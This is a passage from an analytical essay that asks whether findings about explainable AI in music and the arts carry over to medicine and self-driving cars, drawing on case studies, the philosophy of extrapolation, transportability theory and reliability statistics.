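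On the other hand, they might never have invented the method. Their musical properties ruled out the 2017 technique. Hospital data pose the same problem, and that was the only similarity between music and medicine that mattered for this algorithm. A patient's age, for example, comes from a form, and the thickness of the heart wall comes from an outline someone has drawn on the scan.

Medical researchers were also working on readable autoencoders. *DeepSPV* (2024), a paper on estimating spleen volume from ultrasound, lists Attri-VAE among several such systems. One of them, from 2018, diagnosed heart disease from MRI and let people see the features it had learned. Medical researchers might therefore have arrived at a similar loss without help from music, though nobody can know.

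It seems fair to credit music with the algorithm, but music did not serve as a test-bed for it. Nobody used results on melodies to predict how the method would work on hearts, and musicians' experience with the controls played no part. Neither Attri-VAE nor its 2024 successor cites the founding test-bed paper. Both concern the heart, so neither supports the claim for driving.

### From songs to coughs

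In a second case, the link from the arts to medicine or driving is weaker, but the method is more closely related to explanation. The case starts with LIME, a general method published in 2016 for explaining a model's decisions about text and images. LIME divides an input into parts, removes some of them at random and records how the model's output changes. After many rounds it fits a simple formula that gives each part a weight, and the parts with the largest weights are the explanation.

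It is hard to divide sound into parts that mean something to a listener. In *audioLIME*, Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) used software that separates a recording into its sources, such as the voice and the instruments, so that a person can listen to the part of a song that led a program to give it a particular tag. They tried the method on two music-tagging systems.

In *CoughLIME* (2022), Wullenweber, Akman and Schuller applied this idea to programs that detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. They name audioLIME and an earlier musical version, SoundLIME, as forerunners, and explain why they could not simply reuse them. SoundLIME was not designed to produce explanations that people can listen to. AudioLIME was, but it depends on separating sound sources, and a cough has only one.

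So they kept the aim of an explanation people can listen to, but changed how the sound is divided. Their best method cuts the recording at its quiet points, so that each part should contain a whole cough. In a test on 218 recordings, removing the parts with the largest weights changed the detector's answer more often than removing parts at random, which suggests that the explanations were at least partly faithful. This advantage over random removal was about a fifth as large with the most complex of the five methods they tried, which splits the sound mathematically into overlapping layers.

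In this case, work on music did inform the design of a medical tool, much as the founding paper predicted, though CoughLIME does not cite that paper either. Wullenweber and colleagues had to drop the component that made audioLIME specific to music. They also had to test faithfulness anew, using a procedure that other researchers had developed for images. They list testing the explanations with doctors and patients as future work. The detector was far from ready for a clinic, and they note that such programs often perform poorly on recordings from a different collection.

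### Clever Hans in music and in photographs

Bob Sturm, one of the three researchers who created SoundLIME, had already studied models that are right for the wrong reasons, a problem that later became a major concern in medical AI. *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (Sturm, 2014) proposed a way to detect them. The horse is Clever Hans, who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof in Germany in the early 1900s, but was responding to involuntary cues from the people asking the questions.

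*On horses in MIR* (Sturm, 2014), a post to other music researchers, defines a "horse" as a system that appears capable of "a remarkable human feat" but relies on irrelevant characteristics. *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) gives the example of tempo. A program that estimates tempo should respond to the regular spacing of the notes, not the choice of instruments. But if fast pieces in a collection happen to feature one instrument, a program can score well by detecting that instrument.

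The remedy, like the experiments on the real horse, is to change something that should not matter, such as the tone of the recording, and see whether the answers change too. In 2014 Sturm ran two experiments of this general kind on three leading systems with excellent scores. In Queen Mary University of London's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, written for a wider audience, Sturm warns that human-level accuracy may be a sign that a system is using unintended cues.

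Five years after Sturm's test, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) described an image classifier that was good at recognising horses, but sometimes for the wrong reason. Heat maps showed that for some pictures it relied mainly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection carried a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

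A neural network trained for the same task passed this test but relied on a different shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues built a tool that sorts large numbers of heat maps into groups. With it, they found that the network partly recognised aeroplanes by the plain blue borders that the software had added to make the pictures square. They had missed this when they inspected the heat maps by hand.

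The evidence that Sturm's test influenced medicine through this study is weak, even though the source tag is the photographic equivalent of a hospital's marker on a chest X-ray. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the phrase "Clever Hans" to psychology. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, traces the term from animal psychology to machine learning without mentioning music. Since the horse is famous, two groups could easily have borrowed the name separately.

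Sturm's concern had a documented influence within music. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023) groups it with later work that includes a 2019 method for detecting such irrelevant cues in music experiments.

Independent discovery would still support the test-bed claim by showing that classifiers of music and of photographs can fail in the same way, and that the same kind of experiment exposes the failure. The claim depends on the domains being alike, and this would be some evidence that they are, but it would not show that anyone in medicine has learned from music.

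### Harmless pictures that are not art

Google's StylEx method also moved from low-risk images, such as faces and pets, to medical ones. It trains an image generator alongside a classifier and looks for single visible changes that shift the classifier's answer, such as a different ear shape. A person can watch the picture change and see what the classifier responds to.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) applies StylEx to photographs of the outside of the eye, images of the retina and chest X-rays. The classifiers predicted characteristics such as sex, race and high blood pressure. After StylEx found the visible attributes, a panel of technical, medical and social experts discussed what each might mean and whether it pointed to bias. According to the study, the panel found associations that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have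 missed.

An expert has to look at a change in a retinal image and judge whether it reflects disease, the camera or how the hospital selected its patients. Attri-VAE lacked this step, and nobody could have carried it out on images of pets.

StylEx may not have been the only route into medicine either. It relies on StyleGAN, a general-purpose image generator, and *Using StyleGAN for Visual Interpretability of Deep Learning Models on Medical Images* (2021) had already used the same generator to explain medical models, with three radiologists taking part in the evaluation. Both cases support developing explanations on harmless material, but because the technology came from general image research, they give no reason to prefer the arts as the source of that material.

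### Traffic the other way

Music researchers have also borrowed a good deal from general research on interpretability. LIME was a tool for text and images before anyone adapted it to songs. Pati and Lerch built their model on a standard autoencoder and took their interpretability score, with a small change, from a 2018 paper on machine learning in general. For the 2026 arts workshop, Zheng and colleagues proposed borrowing from mechanistic interpretability and alignment research too.

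Attribute regularisation therefore passed from the arts into medicine indirectly. Music researchers applied general tools to a problem of their own, showed that the resulting method also worked on standard images, and published the code. The medical team then picked it up from the image results.

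## What must hold for a finding to carry over?

The heart-imaging team had to retune attribute regularisation and measure interpretability again, although the method had already worked on folk tunes. A test-bed is useful only if it spares people some of that repetition. Toxicologists face the same problem when they draw conclusions about humans from rats, as do economists when they expect a school reform that worked in one country to work in another. Philosophers and statisticians have used such cases to work out when a finding carries over, and much of their work applies to explanations.

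### The extrapolator's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a problem called the extrapolator's circle. Researchers study a substitute because they can't easily study their real target. Before relying on the substitute, they need to know that it resembles the target in the respects that matter. But if they knew that much about the target, they would hardly need the substitute.

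Suppose heat maps help music students notice when a program has misidentified an instrument. Before expecting the same of radiologists, we would need to know that they read heat maps in the same way and that a diagnostic model's mistakes are equally visible in the maps. The obvious way to find out is to watch radiologists use heat maps, but the music experiment was meant to replace that study.

One way to justify applying a finding to a new setting is to assume that the two settings are alike until somebody finds a difference. Oddly, this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about either setting, as Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book. The original test-bed argument comes close to making this assumption, since it gives hardly any reason to expect the same results in a hospital.

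Steel proposes comparative process tracing, in which researchers break the process into stages and compare the substitute with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ. The main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, which cause liver cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins also get more liver cancer, but many of them have hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and a trial would be unethical. So researchers compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better guide to humans without tracing the whole path to cancer in a living person.

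*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains why late stages are especially informative. If every effect has to pass through one stage, a match at that stage means that any earlier differences didn't matter. Khosrowi also notes that at least one other philosopher doubts whether the aflatoxin researchers escaped the circle.

An explanation must pass through several stages to be useful. It must reflect what the model computed, and the user must look at it, understand it, judge whether the AI is wrong and change the decision accordingly. The early stages are easy to check in a hospital. Researchers can test faithfulness on the medical model without involving anyone, and they can ask a few clinicians what a heat map tells them about the model. If either check fails, the result from music will not carry over. If both succeed, it may still not carry over, because every effect also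 depends on a changed decision, which researchers can observe only by running the clinical experiment. Comparative process tracing is therefore better at ruling out a transfer than at confirming one.

Khosrowi finds a related limit in economics. The aflatoxin researchers had records of people who had been exposed and people who had fallen ill, but no such records exist for an intervention that nobody has tried in the target setting. Free bed nets, for example, reduce malaria only if people hang them over their beds, and some people use them for fishing. Data from a region without nets cannot show how people there would use them.

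An explanation tool that no hospital has used is in the same position. Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately and asking people with local knowledge what they would do. A radiologist might say that nobody opens a second window during a busy shift, which would be a good reason to doubt that a result from a music studio carries over. People do not always predict their own behaviour well, as Khosrowi acknowledges, but an afternoon of interviews costs little compared with a trial.

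### Adjusting for who the users are

Sometimes the differences between two settings are known, and the question is how to allow for them. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed a mathematical theory of when this is possible, which they call transportability. Their simplest example is a treatment tested in Los Angeles that someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities, the New York effect is easy to calculate:

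effect in the target = sum over all groups of (effect in the group × the group's share of the target population)

The same calculation works for explanations. Suppose an explanation raises the share of AI errors that people catch by 20 percentage points among novices and by 2 points among experts. These numbers are invented, as are the shares in the table.

| Group | Gain in points | Share in music study | Contribution | Share in clinic | Contribution |
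|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 20 | 80% | 16.0 | 10% | 2.0 |
| Experts | 2 | 20% | 0.4 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Average gain | | | 16.4 | | 3.8 |

The explanation works as well for each kind of person in the hospital as in the music study, but a hospital that relied on the study's headline figure would expect more than four times the benefit it would get.

The mix of users can also change which method is best. Suppose a second explanation gives novices 10 points and experts 6. Its average gain would be 9.2 points in the music study, compared with 16.4 for the first explanation, but 6.4 points in the clinic, compared with 3.8. Anyone who chose a method for the clinic from the music study's averages alone would pick the wrong one.

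This prediction holds only if the effect within each group stays the same. Suppose the clinic is an emergency department where staff have ten seconds to look at the explanation. Novices now gain only 5 points, and experts lose 3 because the heat map draws their eyes away from the scan. The true average is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.2 points. The formula still predicts a gain of 3.8, so a hospital relying on it would introduce a tool that makes its staff slightly worse at catching errors. Risk could also raise or lower the effect, since fear of missing a tumour might make experts study the explanation more carefully or ignore the AI altogether.

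Researchers can partly fix this by running the music study with and without a ten-second limit and treating hurried and unhurried users as separate groups. But this works only for differences that someone has thought of and can reproduce, and a music study can't reproduce the risk to a patient's life.

The choice of groups matters too. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers have no record of people's ages, so they group them by language skills. If people in the two cities acquire those skills at different ages, two people with the same skills may respond quite differently to the treatment. Grouping users of explanations by their experience with AI tools has the same problem, since the person with the least such experience may be a first-year student in a music study but the most senior consultant in a hospital. The simple formula also fails if the explanation changes which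 group people belong to, as it would if researchers grouped users by how long they spend on each case.

To keep track of such assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked means claiming that it works the same way in both. If researchers have to mark every mechanism, no finding carries over. For the test-bed argument, such a diagram would replace the general claim that the arts resemble medicine with specific claims that a cardiologist or a driving researcher could dispute one by one.

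Khosrowi warns that reweighting deals with only the shallowest kind of difference, where two settings have different shares of each group. Settings can also differ in how strongly, or even in which direction, a factor changes the effect. A long explanation may help a composer who enjoys exploring but hinder a driver who has two seconds. A causal link may also exist in one setting and be missing in the other. For example, an explanation can't help a composer catch errors if there is no right answer.

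Some evidence suggests that such differences are large in practice. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI generally did better than people alone, and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation. Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay and take part in many of these experiments, tended to gain less than other people. AI alone clearly outperformed people in decision tasks, but not in creation tasks. This matters for the arts, where most tasks involve creating something.

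About 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Vaccaro and colleagues call their analysis of the causes exploratory. They also analyzed each feature of the experiments separately, so their analysis doesn't show whether explanations help as much with creating as with deciding.

### Which tasks are alike?

Reweighting requires someone to know which differences matter. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a list for explanations. They suggested that two tasks call for similar explanations if they match in these respects:

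- whether the user wants to understand the model in general or one particular decision
- which part of the problem the designers could not fully specify, and how serious the gap is
- how much time the user has
- how experienced the user is

On this view, knowing the domain tells us little about whether a finding will carry over. Doshi-Velez and Kim compare preventing medical errors at the bedside to spotting inappropriate posts on social media, since both involve a fairly quick decision about a single case. A scientist looking for patterns in a large biological dataset has hours or days, and wants general understanding. Bedside medicine may therefore have more in common with moderating a website than with medical research.

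The melody generator and the heart model match poorly on this list. A musician dragging a dot wants to know what a control does in general and hears the result at once, whereas a cardiologist wants the grounds for one diagnosis and can usually take longer over it. The melody generator's designers could not specify the musician's taste, and the heart model's designers could not specify all the ways a diagnosis might go wrong. A program that names the instruments in a recording would match diagnosis much better, because it gives one answer about one case and an expert can check it. This is a problem for the test-bed claim, because the musical tasks most like medicine seem to involve the least creative work.

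The list is a set of hypotheses, and Doshi-Velez and Kim also described how to test them. They imagined a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would record how well that method worked for that task. Researchers could then use the statistical techniques behind film recommendations to find hidden features that tasks share and predict which methods would suit a new task. A table with rows for music and for heart scans would directly test the claim that the arts are a useful test-bed. But every cell needs a study with real users, and nobody appears to have filled in such a table on any useful scale.

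Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. At the most demanding level, real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. At the middle level, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one, such as predicting from an explanation what the model will do. At the least demanding level, researchers use no human participants and calculate a score as a proxy for the explanation's quality.

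The interpretability scores for melodies and heart scans belong to the lowest of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation, which involves no experiments with people. They recommend this level mainly for measures that such experiments have already validated, or for methods that are still immature. The punk band's sessions with the melody generator tested real users on a real task, but only for music. For medicine, the sessions count at most as the middle level, where people do a simplified version of the real task. Even that is generous, because punk songwriting wasn't designed as a simplified version of diagnosis.

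Automated tests of an explanation method can be a poor guide to how well it helps people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which heat maps helped people understand an image classifier on two sets of pictures but not on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. All three faithfulness measures in the experiments were poor predictors of how useful a method would be.

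### Conditions for each kind of transfer

An algorithm, evidence of faithfulness, evidence of usefulness and evidence good enough to permit use each need something different from the new setting.

For an **algorithm** to carry over, the new setting has to supply everything it takes as input. Hospital data met this condition for attribute regularisation, but coughs did not for audioLIME. Developers can usually check the condition by looking at the data.

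For **evidence of faithfulness** to carry over, the two models would have to process their inputs in the same way in the respects the test depended on. This is hard to establish even for nearly identical models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined 36 small language models of four sizes, all trained on the same text from different random starting points. Components that attend to the previous word or word fragment emerged at about the same point in training across the models, but their position in the network varied much more. A finding about when these components emerge would therefore carry over fairly well, but not one about their position.

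A song classifier and a heart-scan model have far less in common than these language models do. But a faithfulness test needs only the model and some scans, so repeating it on the heart-scan model is easier than arguing that the music result still applies. Music research can still contribute the test and a list of failures to check for, such as controls that predict a property well but do not change it.

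For **evidence of usefulness** to carry over, researchers need to know how much an explanation helps each group of users and what mix of users the new setting has. They also need a reason to think the effect within each group will be the same there. Finally, they need to know how much room there is for improvement. If clinicians already catch 95% of an AI's errors unaided, an explanation can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points.

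*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments with written text, one in which people tried to detect deceptive texts and one in which they judged whether a text was positive or negative. The tasks differed substantially in how much explanations could add to what people managed without them. The paper recommends first trying a task on some participants without explanations, which a hospital could do before applying any result from music.

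**Evidence good enough to permit use** would carry over only if the body that grants permission accepted all these assumptions in place of direct evidence. The extrapolator's circle is hardest to escape here, because the best support for the assumptions would be results from the clinic or the road.

### The experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would put the same explanation methods through an artistic task and a clinical one, with the same measures in both.

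A study could test whether findings carry over from music to medicine by using sound in both. Musicians would hear short recordings along with an AI's verdict on which instrument is playing, and clinicians would hear heartbeats along with an AI's verdict on whether there is a murmur. Both tasks involve judging single cases whose answers are independently known. The researchers would make both AIs right 80% of the time, allow the same time for each case and recruit novices and experts for both tasks. Some participants would get only the verdict. Others would also see a confidence figure or a heat map over a picture of the sound, or hear the excerpt that most influenced the AI.

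The study should measure both how often people reject wrong verdicts and how often they accept right ones, because an explanation that made people reject everything would score well on the first measure. Before collecting clinical data, the researchers should publish a prediction for the clinic, calculated from each group's music results.

For a test-bed, the ranking of the methods matters more than the exact gains. A hospital that can try only one method needs to know which to pick, even if it helps less than it did in music. The researchers should compare the rankings after adjusting for the mix of users, because the mix alone can reverse them. They should also include a second clinical task, such as listening to lungs. If the rankings for hearts and lungs differ as much as those for hearts and instruments, the problem is not specific to music.

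That yardstick is necessary because rankings of explanation methods are unstable even within one field. When a faithfulness test removes part of an image, the tester must fill the gap, for example with noise or plausible content. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice can change which method ranks best. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that popular measures give inconsistent results across models, datasets and even stages of training. Using the same measure in two domains may still not be enough, because a black patch that looks strange in a painting looks normal at the edge of an MRI scan.

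Rankings also depend on who judges. In a study of animal photographs described in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), people with experience of explanation methods tended to prefer one method, while people without it preferred another. The results in *DocXEval* (2026) are slightly more encouraging. Rankings were similar across several document-reading tasks, although many of the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

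The nearest thing to a paired experiment on explanations is an older study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). It gave people sets of rules that supposedly explained an AI's recommendations. In one version the AI recommended meals to aliens, which was meant to feel low-risk, and in the other it recommended medicines to them. The questions had the same logic in both versions. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 crowdworkers and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long over an answer.

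Each newly defined concept in the rules added about six seconds to the response time in both versions. Writing a concept out in full, instead of defining it separately, saved about 13 seconds with medicines and 8 with meals. Of the 21 effects that were statistically significant in at least one version, 19 clearly went in the same direction in both, and none clearly reversed.

This is encouraging, but the two versions differed in little more than vocabulary. Calling a task medical did not change which rules were hard to follow. In both versions, the participants were lay people and nobody was in danger. The experiment also compared variations of one kind of explanation rather than different methods.

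In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) studied how people apply their understanding of one AI to another. Someone who has learned how a model weighs the risk factors for heart disease may wrongly apply the same weights to diabetes, although chest pain points more strongly to heart disease. Wang and colleagues designed explanations that state how the weights change from one model to the next. These helped people understand the second model better than separate explanations did, but took more mental effort. If people need help applying what they learned about one disease model to another, a clinician's experience with explanations of music could easily mislead as well as help.

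*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) studied trust instead of explanations, but its design is close to what is needed to check the test-bed claim. It combined a new experiment, in which 166 people watched a simulated ultrasound scan for blood clots, with an earlier one in which 157 people received academic advice. Both used the same conditions and nearly the same questions. When the human expert made mistakes, people rated the expert lower on all eight measures, with no significant difference between the two domains.

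Another result did not carry over. In medicine, an AI that automatically monitored the technician raised the technician's average rating for expertise from 4.61 to 5.71. In academic advising it made no significant difference, so anyone relying on the advising study would have missed the effect. Kim and colleagues could not establish why the domains differed. The stakes may explain it, but so may the format, since people used the advising system interactively and only watched a video of the scan.

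## Are the arts as demanding, and what does low risk buy?

The test-bed argument assumes that AI in the arts has to be about as reliable as in medicine or driving, and that its failures do much less harm. The first assumption is true of some properties of a system, especially its timing, but far from true of others. The second is mostly right, though low risk also limits what researchers can learn.

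### The demands of a live performance

A digital drum has to sound almost as soon as a player hits it, as an acoustic drum does. A widely used guideline from 2002 allows a delay of less than 10 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) between action and sound, varying by less than 1 millisecond. For *Action-sound Latency and the Perceived Quality of Digital Musical Instruments* (2018), Jack, Mehrabi and colleagues built a percussion instrument from eight ceramic tiles and tested it with steady delays of 0, 10 and 20 milliseconds, and with a 10-millisecond delay that varied by up to 3 milliseconds either way. Professional percussionists and amateur musicians both preferred no delay to the 20-millisecond delay or the varying one. Neither group rated the steady 10-millisecond delay significantly worse than no delay.

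Players can get used to a steady delay by striking slightly early, but they cannot correct for one that keeps changing. In *Action-Sound Latency*, McPherson, Jack and Moro (2016) measured the delay in common ways of connecting a sensor to sound software and found that almost none met the guideline. One popular setup averaged 8.2 milliseconds at its fastest settings, but took more than 10 milliseconds about 12% of the time.

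Few explanations in medicine or driving need to arrive that fast. A car doing 70 miles per hour travels about a foot in 10 milliseconds, and its driver needs around a second to react to anything. A radiologist would not notice the delay. Percussion is more demanding in this respect. Three years before the claim about explainable AI, Jack and colleagues called digital instruments a good testing ground for how delay affects people who use computers, because musicians have such fine control and performance demands so much of them. This claim is easier to defend than the later one because it is about one measurable property and includes a reason why music is a severe test of it.

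Even within music, how fast a system must respond varies. Players of the theremin, an instrument played without touch, start to notice delays at 20 to 30 milliseconds, though in slow passages they may not notice even 100. A composer working alone can wait several seconds. Delay was barely a problem for the melody generator in the founding paper, because the team had computed all its outputs in advance.

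Performers also cannot start over when a system fails, but they are experts who can often improvise until it recovers, which a passenger in a driverless car cannot do.

### A thousand concerts and 275 million miles

Reliability also means failing rarely. Suppose an AI accompanist has played 1,000 concerts without a failure. To work out what such a record shows, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, used a standard formula:

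C = 1 − Rⁿ

Here n is the number of trials without a failure, R is the chance that any one trial succeeds, and C is the confidence level. For 1,000 concerts and 95% confidence, R is 99.7%, so the failure rate is probably below 0.3% per concert. More exactly, if the rate were 0.3% or higher, 1,000 concerts without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

Most musicians would be happy with a 0.3% failure rate, since someone who gives 100 concerts a year would have a failure about once every three years. But Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the robotaxi company Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. If 0.3% of those rides failed, there would be about 150 failures a day.

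This would be worse if the car hit somebody than if it stopped and stranded its passenger. Kalra and Paddock took their benchmarks from the 2013 rates for American drivers: 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table applies the formula to each rate at 95% confidence. The hours are based on two-hour concerts and an average driving speed of 25 miles per hour, the figure in the RAND report.

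| Failure | Rate to rule out | Clean record needed | Hours of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accompanist breaks down | 0.3% per concert | 1,000 concerts | 2,000 |
| Reported crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles | 63,000 |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 156,000 |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 11 million |

An accompanist would need to play 5.5 million concerts without a failure to match the hours in the last row, or 55,000 years at 100 concerts a year. The claim of "similar reliability" is therefore doubtful unless it refers to similar kinds of failure. If rebooting on stage is equivalent to a car stalling harmlessly, musicians may well want as much reliability as passengers do, but the arts have no equivalent of the last row.

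The minimum of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the same approach would require about 435 million miles, and it would show only that the cars were no worse than human drivers. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, researchers would need about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not prove the cars safe enough before they went on sale, since 100 cars driving day and night would take 12.5 years to reach even the minimum.

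Ten years later, Waymo has nearly covered that distance, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and its figures imply about three such crashes. Because Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, these totals don't show whether it is close to meeting the RAND standard. Independent researchers found that its cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

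A long driving record can also go out of date. In Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Bryan Reimer of MIT's AgeLab points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

A record in one setting is also weak evidence about performance in another. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered a construction closure on a Californian freeway, and in a separate incident one tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Six days later the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, although nobody had been hurt. Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in May, but its cars had kept entering construction zones. Because a whole fleet runs on similar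 software, one fault can affect many cars at once, whereas a fault in a musician's system usually spoils one concert.

Medicine has the same difficulty with rare cases. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 people screened have cancer. A program that classified everyone as healthy would be right 99.5% of the time. By the RAND formula, a program would have to detect about 300 cancers in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1% of them, and finding 300 cancers would mean screening about 60,000 people. The heart model did poorly on a different type of MRI, so even that result might not hold if the hospital then bought a new scanner.

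All this applies to explanations too. If an explanation method gives no misleading explanations for 1,000 songs, it probably gives them for fewer than 0.3% of similar songs. But a doctor most needs a faithful explanation for an unusual patient, and the songs provide no evidence about that patient.

### What low risk buys

A musician can try an unfinished tool at the next rehearsal, as the punk band did with the melody generator. Testing self-driving cars on public roads is much slower and needs far more supervision. Developers almost always kept a trained operator at the wheel during such tests. Google's cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, but researchers who compared this record with that of human drivers could not draw conclusions about injuries or deaths.

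Low risk also lets researchers cause failures on purpose. Jack and colleagues made their instrument worse and asked drummers what they thought of it. No hospital would delay a surgeon's display at random during an operation. Researchers studying explanations could similarly give musicians a false heat map and see whether they noticed. They can also test false heat maps on old scans, away from patients, but the musicians would be using the tool for their real work.

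Researchers can also collect failures quickly when nobody has to prevent them. If a tool misreads one musical phrase in 20, testing it on 200 phrases in an afternoon gives them about ten errors to study.

Some artists look for errors, as Jamal Knight and colleagues did with their motion-tracking glitches. Bryan-Kinns distinguishes asking what makes a system glitch from asking why it made a decision. In their 2025 manifesto, Bryan-Kinns and colleagues value glitches partly because they can show a system's limits. At the first arts workshop, Luís Arandas and colleagues presented a related project that steered through an image generator to make film footage exposing the bias in the generator's training.

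An artist who wants to produce a glitch on demand has to find the conditions that trigger it, and so does an engineer who wants to remove it. Finding those conditions may be the most useful thing artists could do for engineers, few of whom would spend months exploring a fault they could simply train away.

But artists choose the errors that interest them. They might exhibit a tracking error that bends a dancer's arm through her chest, because the image is striking, and ignore one that places every knee two centimetres too low, though the second could matter more to a physiotherapist measuring how well a patient walks. A collection of glitches chosen this way is therefore a poor guide to which errors are common, and perhaps a worse guide to which are dangerous.

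What counts as a good explanation also depends on whether errors are harmless. Hanjie Yu and colleagues observed at the same workshop that creative work proceeds by trial and error, and Bryan-Kinns suggests that explanations should make this easier. The melody generator does, because users can always drag the dot back. A doctor can experiment with a diagnostic model on a screen, but can't try a diagnosis on a patient and then undo it. An explanation that works because people can recover from their mistakes may be much less useful when they can't.

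### Errors that can be repaired

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, defines a low-stakes situation as one where "we care very little about any small number of decisions". We care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining will eventually fix it and the total harm will be small.

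Christiano also puts this mathematically. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, k the number of decisions made before retraining can catch up, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, to roughly

ρ × k × √T

For example, suppose a bad decision loses at most 1 unit and retraining takes 100 decisions to catch up. Ignoring a constant factor, the total loss after a million decisions is 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is 1 million units, or 0.01 per decision. Mathematicians can prove this kind of limit only for models simpler than neural networks, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks too.

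The limit means little if ρ × k, the damage a system can do before anyone retrains it, is large compared with everything at stake. Christiano calls the other half of the problem "handling catastrophes". His essay is about AI systems that might do irreversible harm to the world, so applying it to one patient or one car takes the idea beyond its original scope. Stakes also depend on the point of view. A company that provides half a million rides a week can average its losses over all of them, but a single crash can kill a passenger.

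A low-risk test-bed is likely to miss how much rare errors matter when the stakes are higher. Suppose one explanation method saves its user a minute in 99 cases out of 100, but misleads the user in the other case and wastes ten minutes. The average saving is 0.89 minutes. A second method saves half a minute every time and never misleads. Musicians would sensibly prefer the first. If the misleading case in a clinic were a missed tumour, doctors should prefer the second. Relying on the music study would therefore lead to the wrong choice for the clinic, even if both methods behaved identically in the two settings.

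Work in the arts leaves out rare disasters, the part of the problem that makes medicine and driving different. It still seems reasonable for researchers to learn in the arts how to make explanations clear and quick to use, then deal with rare disasters elsewhere. Another of Christiano's arguments could support this. When a problem is too big to solve at once, it makes sense to isolate an easier part, because solving that part is real progress.

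People can learn about harmful errors from harmless ones when both have the same cause. A car that drives into an empty construction zone could also drive into one full of workers, which is why regulators did not wait for an injury. A wrong note in a song has no dangerous equivalent. The exception would be an error in the explanation method itself, such as a heat map that stays the same when the model changes, because that fault could affect explanations of both songs and medical scans.

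### Low risk for whom?

Christiano warns that even when no single decision matters much, things can still get worse in "a thousand tiny pieces". Many artists have a similar fear about AI. A few million generated songs might put a composer out of work, even though no single song would.

Bryan-Kinns and colleagues repeat in the founding paper that the arts avoid the risks of life-critical domains, but soon afterwards they describe risks within the arts. AI might harm artistic practice and livelihoods, devalue human creativity, or remove people from the creative process. It might also make music more uniform and push aside skills and traditions that it cannot easily reproduce. They admit that their own system could add to this, because it learned from one genre and its output may sound like its training tunes.

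The second premise therefore holds for death and physical injury but not for every kind of harm. Most of these dangers come from widespread commercial use, and a study with three musicians adds very little to them. But using the arts as a test-bed creates another problem, because artists do the testing while patients, passengers and companies may get most of the benefit.

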